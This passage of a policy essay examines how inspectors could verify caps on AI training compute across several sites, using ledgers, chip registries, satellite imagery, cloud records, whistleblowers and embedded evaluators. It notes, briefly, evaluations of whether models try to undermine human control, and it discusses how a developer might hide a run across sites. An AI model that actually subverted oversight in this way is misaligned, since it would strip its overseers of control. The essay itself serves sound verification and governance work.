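Using the same name for a job at every site lets inspectors compare the sites' accounts. If Wisconsin's account lists a job shared with Atlanta and Atlanta's account omits it, at least one account is wrong. The developer would also have to list rollouts under the RL run they belong to, because otherwise they would be counted in the hours for inference.

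### A ledger for five sites

Suppose a developer uses 600,000 H100s at five sites, and an agreement caps training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer owns one site and rents the others from three cloud providers. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in an hour. After 90 days, the inspectors have this ledger:

| Site | Owner | Chips | Chip-hours available | Unexplained | Unexplained chip-hours | FLOP these could supply |
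|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | 200,000 | 432 million | 6% | 25.9 million | $3.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| B | Provider 1 | 150,000 | 324 million | 5% | 16.2 million | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| C | Provider 1 | 120,000 | 259 million | 6% | 15.6 million | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| D | Provider 2 | 80,000 | 173 million | 7% | 12.1 million | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| E | Provider 3 | 50,000 | 108 million | 8% | 8.6 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
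| Total | | 600,000 | 1,296 million | 6% | 78.4 million | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |

None of the sites looks unusual, since chips fail, engineers restart jobs, and machines wait for work. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of the large AI data centers it tracks at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, so records that explain 94% of a site's chip-hours are good. But the five sites' unexplained hours together are enough for a prohibited run, even though Site A's alone would supply little more than a third of one.

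The total doesn't prove that a run took place, because many of the unexplained hours may be useless for training. Site A's 6% could mean that every chip was idle for about an hour and a half a day, in gaps of a few minutes. It could also mean that 12,000 chips were missing from the job records for the entire 90 days, which is much more suspicious. Inspectors therefore need to know which chips had unexplained hours and when. They should also look for gaps that recur at the same time every night, since Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets groups of chips join and leave a run.

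Power readings can settle some of these questions, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. If doubts remain, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate one part of the ledger, or demand more intrusive monitoring there. They could then require the operator to pause the cluster, or impose partial penalties.

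### How much can stay unexplained

The share of chip-hours that inspectors can leave unexplained depends on the cap and the size of the fleet. If $N$ is the number of chips, $T$ the number of hours, $r$ the FLOP each chip performs in an hour and $F_{\text{cap}}$ the cap, the unexplained share $u$ must satisfy

$$u < \frac{F_{\text{cap}}}{N \, r \, T}$$

For the 600,000 chips over 90 days, inspectors could leave about 5.4% of the compute unexplained. Over a year this falls to 1.3%, because a developer could accumulate unexplained hours for longer. A higher cap is much easier to check. With a cap of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, inspectors could leave 27% unexplained over 90 days. With the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty, they could leave only 0.05%, which is far too small a margin for a method that relies on job records and power bills. Compute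 accounting is therefore best suited to rules on the largest runs.

The hours in the "explained" column are also somewhat uncertain, since inspectors test only a sample. As with training steps, almost 5% of the explained hours could still be false after 59 clean checks. In this ledger, that 5% could supply $8.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, almost enough for another prohibited run. Inspectors would need about 600 clean checks to bring the figure down to 0.5%, and even this assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it.

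A developer could also combine a little false accounting at declared sites with a few undeclared chips. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each type of violation. In the example, inspectors would then have to explain all but 2.7% of the chip-hours over 90 days.

### Is the list of chips complete?

A developer's ledger can balance even if it leaves out a site, so inspectors need information from sources other than the developer to check that it includes every site.

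A chip registry would start at the factory. Each chip would get an entry with its serial number, owner and location, and the owner would update it whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Inspectors could then compare production with the chips they can find:

$$\text{missing chips} = \text{chips made} - \text{chips located} - \text{chips confirmed scrapped}$$

Baker and colleagues don't think declaring individual chips is strictly necessary, but they expect it to make verification easier. The hard part is finding chips that companies bought before the registry existed. US export controls have a related weakness. They depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether a buyer has diverted it through another country, but Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide no way to check either.

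Location verification could keep the registry up to date without constant visits. A trusted server would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than about 200 km of fiber away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The method works only if the owner can't copy the key to another machine.

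Chips with built-in meters to count their operations could fill in much of the ledger automatically. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. An agreement signed soon would have to work without them.

Current sales records are rough. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a database of chip sales that put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. A 1% error would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach nearly five times the $10^{26}$ cap in 90 days. An agreement could give inspectors the manufacturers' actual shipping records, which would be far more precise.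 Wasil and colleagues also propose using customs data and financial intelligence to detect chips and large purchases that a government hasn't reported.

### Finding data centers from above

Satellite images and building permits can reveal sites that a developer has left off its list. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group compiles its database of AI data centers, describes looking for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. Analysts often start from a news report or a permit and then search the area. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found the site by comparing buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

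They estimate the size of a site mainly from its cooling equipment:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead accounts for heat from other equipment. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. The group estimated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha had a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

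Satellite images are much better for finding a large site than for auditing one, partly because analysts can misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, they initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This is good for research, but if the number of chips is equally uncertain, a site with an estimated 100,000 H100s could easily have 140,000, and over 90 days the extra 40,000 could perform $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

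On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 44% in September. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%. The worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data, so an error in the sales figures would also change the coverage figure.

Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries. It has started to fill some of the gaps, and in November it published an analysis of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest site in the world.

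Other gaps would be harder to fill. Sites under 100 megawatts attract less attention, but together they could hold many chips. A standard Amazon data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, but it has no obvious cooling fans outside. Some local governments don't put permits online, and permits describe plans that may change. A developer who wanted to hide a site would choose one with these features, so the chance of finding it this way is probably well below 46%.

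Some clusters are too small for satellites to help much, and MIRI found that someone could train a model by combining small unregistered clusters. Its proposed safeguards therefore don't depend on spotting buildings. At the start of the agreement, countries would locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing AI chips, leaving few for a secret project. MIRI also proposes rewards and protection for whistleblowers, challenge inspections, and the limit on memory that it introduced in April 2026. Evidence from a single cluster could lead inspectors to the others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a large operation could stay secret under all these measures, but they require cooperation on a scale that countries have not yet attempted.

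### Chips rented from several owners

Even with a perfect map of data centers, inspectors wouldn't know who was using the chips. Epoch AI notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from hyperscalers such as Oracle and Amazon, and that the arrangement for any given site is often secret.

According to Ansari, cloud companies already record the types of chips a customer uses, the chip-hours, the network layout, the power draw and the bandwidth for billing and fraud detection. He rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. But each provider's records cover only its own chips, and a developer's own data centers may not appear in any of them.

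In the five-site ledger, Provider 1 has a more complete view than any other cloud company. The unexplained hours at its two sites would supply $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, less than half the cap. Provider 1 could investigate honestly, find no sign of a prohibited run, and be right about its own sites. Only someone with records from all three providers and the developer could add up the total.

Cloud providers could also verify who their customers are, including who ultimately owns them, as banks do. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at its data or code, and issue warnings as the customer approaches a threshold. This would help detect a new customer that suddenly rented a large cluster, but it would do little to distinguish between existing large customers, since running a popular chatbot could by itself use enough chip-hours to trigger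 a warning.

Inspectors would need all providers to identify each customer the same way and send their figures to one place. Rival companies would be reluctant to show each other their contracts, so an outside body would have to add up the figures. Reporting duties could also help decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider's failure to report a violation it could reasonably have detected may indicate that it was complicit.

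### What people and company records add

A developer's offices are often a better place than a data center to learn how a training run is divided. Engineers need to know which machines are working on the run, how far it has progressed and what has failed. Training logs record much of this, and the software that assigns jobs to chips keeps another record. Inspectors could compare both with power bills and invoices from cloud providers. A developer can falsify its own logs, but it would need its suppliers' help to falsify the invoices too.

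Interviews can test the records and reveal sites missing from them. Inspectors could compare accounts of the same week from the staff who allocate chips, the engineers who repair failed runs and the accountants who pay for the computing. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to introduce but don't know how effective they would be, because people can coordinate their stories or lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

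Whistleblowers could report a violation without waiting for an inspector to ask the right question. Suppose $n$ people know about a secret run, and each has an independent chance $p$ of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person has a 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 64% among 50 people and 98% among 200. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real people don't. A government could choose loyal staff and threaten them all with the same punishment, which might reduce each person's chance of reporting almost to zero. Baker and colleagues therefore say that the value of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

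Dividing a run among more sites brings in more technicians, but few of them may realize what they are contributing to. A technician who replaces servers at Site D, for example, may know only that the chips are busy. The people most able to report the whole run are those who plan it and assign the chips, and the developer needs some of them no matter how many sites it uses.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, which need less preparation. If an agreement had to start soon, much of the evidence about a company's whole computing supply would therefore have to come from people.

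### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began letting outsiders examine more of their internal work in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concerned whether AI agents could start operating without their developers' control, which is very different from an audit of computing, but it is a useful precedent because four rivals gave confidential information to the same outside group.

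In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators could watch models develop during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic promised to pause a run, embedded evaluators would be well placed to check whether it had done so. But the company added that there were no standards yet for what information evaluators should see.

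Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither description mentions an audit of chips or training runs. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see.

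By December 2026, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | Access or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow access; needs approval to publish | Chemical and biological risks |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Early stage | Model evaluations and safeguards |
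| OpenAI | METR | Samples of models and records from one run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging training runs |

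METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. Its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

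It is less clear whether METR can see Anthropic's computing use at every site. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't publish, and offers evaluators deep access as an alternative, which suggests that METR may see some of this information. But news searches turn up no public statement that METR or any other evaluator can see a complete chip inventory or the work done at each site.

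Two of the stated limits on METR's access would also hinder a full audit. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Without the number of active parameters, it would be hard to estimate a run's total FLOP from the model and its training data, so METR would need reliable figures for chip-hours instead. METR also can't access customer data, so it couldn't re-run real customer requests to confirm that chips were serving users. METR agreed to these limits for a risk assessment, and they may be reasonable for that purpose.

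OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on November 16, covers the four outside groups in the table. OpenAI's terms, quoted by thezvi, let assessors use some internal resources, including saved models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can sample saved models, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest frontier RL run.

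With that access, METR might be able to confirm that this run had stopped, for instance by checking when OpenAI saved each version of the model. But it couldn't use that run's records to rule out another run at a different site. METR's assessment also isn't meant to verify pauses.

The other groups' work is even further from compute accounting. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will monitor training runs, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix unwanted behavior.

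Critics have focused on how much control OpenAI keeps. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An auditor looking for a hidden training run would need to choose whom to interview, because the developer could otherwise offer only people who knew nothing about it.

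Time is another limitation. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's. Checking a company-wide ledger would involve far more records, and the auditors would also have to visit data centers and question cloud providers.

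An auditor also needs to be independent of the company it checks. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A government relying on an auditor to verify a rival country's compliance would probably insist on choosing the auditor.

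The companies could extend these arrangements to cover computing without waiting for new hardware. An evaluator would need the full list of owned and rented chips, the job records for each site, the right to check them with cloud providers, and permission to visit sites chosen at random. Anthropic and OpenAI could then publish the evaluator's conclusion without publishing the records. This would be good evidence about a company that was trying to comply, but weaker evidence about a government that could order everyone involved to lie.

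### The dispute over whether this is realistic

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that many AI agreements need no speculative advances in technology. Some could rely on existing hardware, while others would require major investment in new equipment. They expect rules on data center computing to become verifiable within a few years of serious effort.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that governing distributed computing is unrealistic. In his view, AI is a product of distributed computing as a whole, including the devices, networks, software and data that people use for everything else. A government that wanted to control AI would therefore have to control all of those too.

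Supporters of compute accounting can reply that they want to monitor a much smaller part of this system. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They also argue that inspectors can account for these chips less intrusively than for electricity, which has many uses unrelated to AI, or for software and data, which are much easier to hide.

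This answers Mueller's objection fairly well for rules on the largest training runs, as long as those runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips. It is less convincing for rules with low thresholds. Under MIRI's treaty, for example, governments would have to watch much smaller groups of chips all the time. The lower the threshold, the closer verification comes to the general oversight of computing that Mueller considers unrealistic.

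Mueller's argument also gets stronger over time, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous, and better algorithms let developers do more with each one. Baker and colleagues accept that it is probably impossible to prevent developers indefinitely from using a fixed amount of computing or reaching a fixed level of capability. They would use verification to oversee the newest and most capable models while others prepare defenses. Ansari warns that governments have limited time, because chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies long enough to develop and install the necessary hardware.

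Harack and colleagues' forecast depends on serious effort, which would include persuading rival governments to admit inspectors and cloud companies to share records of their customers' work. That persuasion may be harder than developing the technology. A Lawfare article that builds on a report about international AI verification similarly concludes that such verification is possible but not trivial.

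A trial with one willing developer and its cloud providers would test some of these claims without a treaty. It would show how many chip-hours remain unexplained at real sites, how much investigation it takes to reduce them, and whether the providers' figures agree with the developer's. If honest companies couldn't get the unexplained share below about 5%, inspectors would be unlikely to enforce a $10^{26}$ FLOP cap against a developer with 600,000 H100s using the same method.
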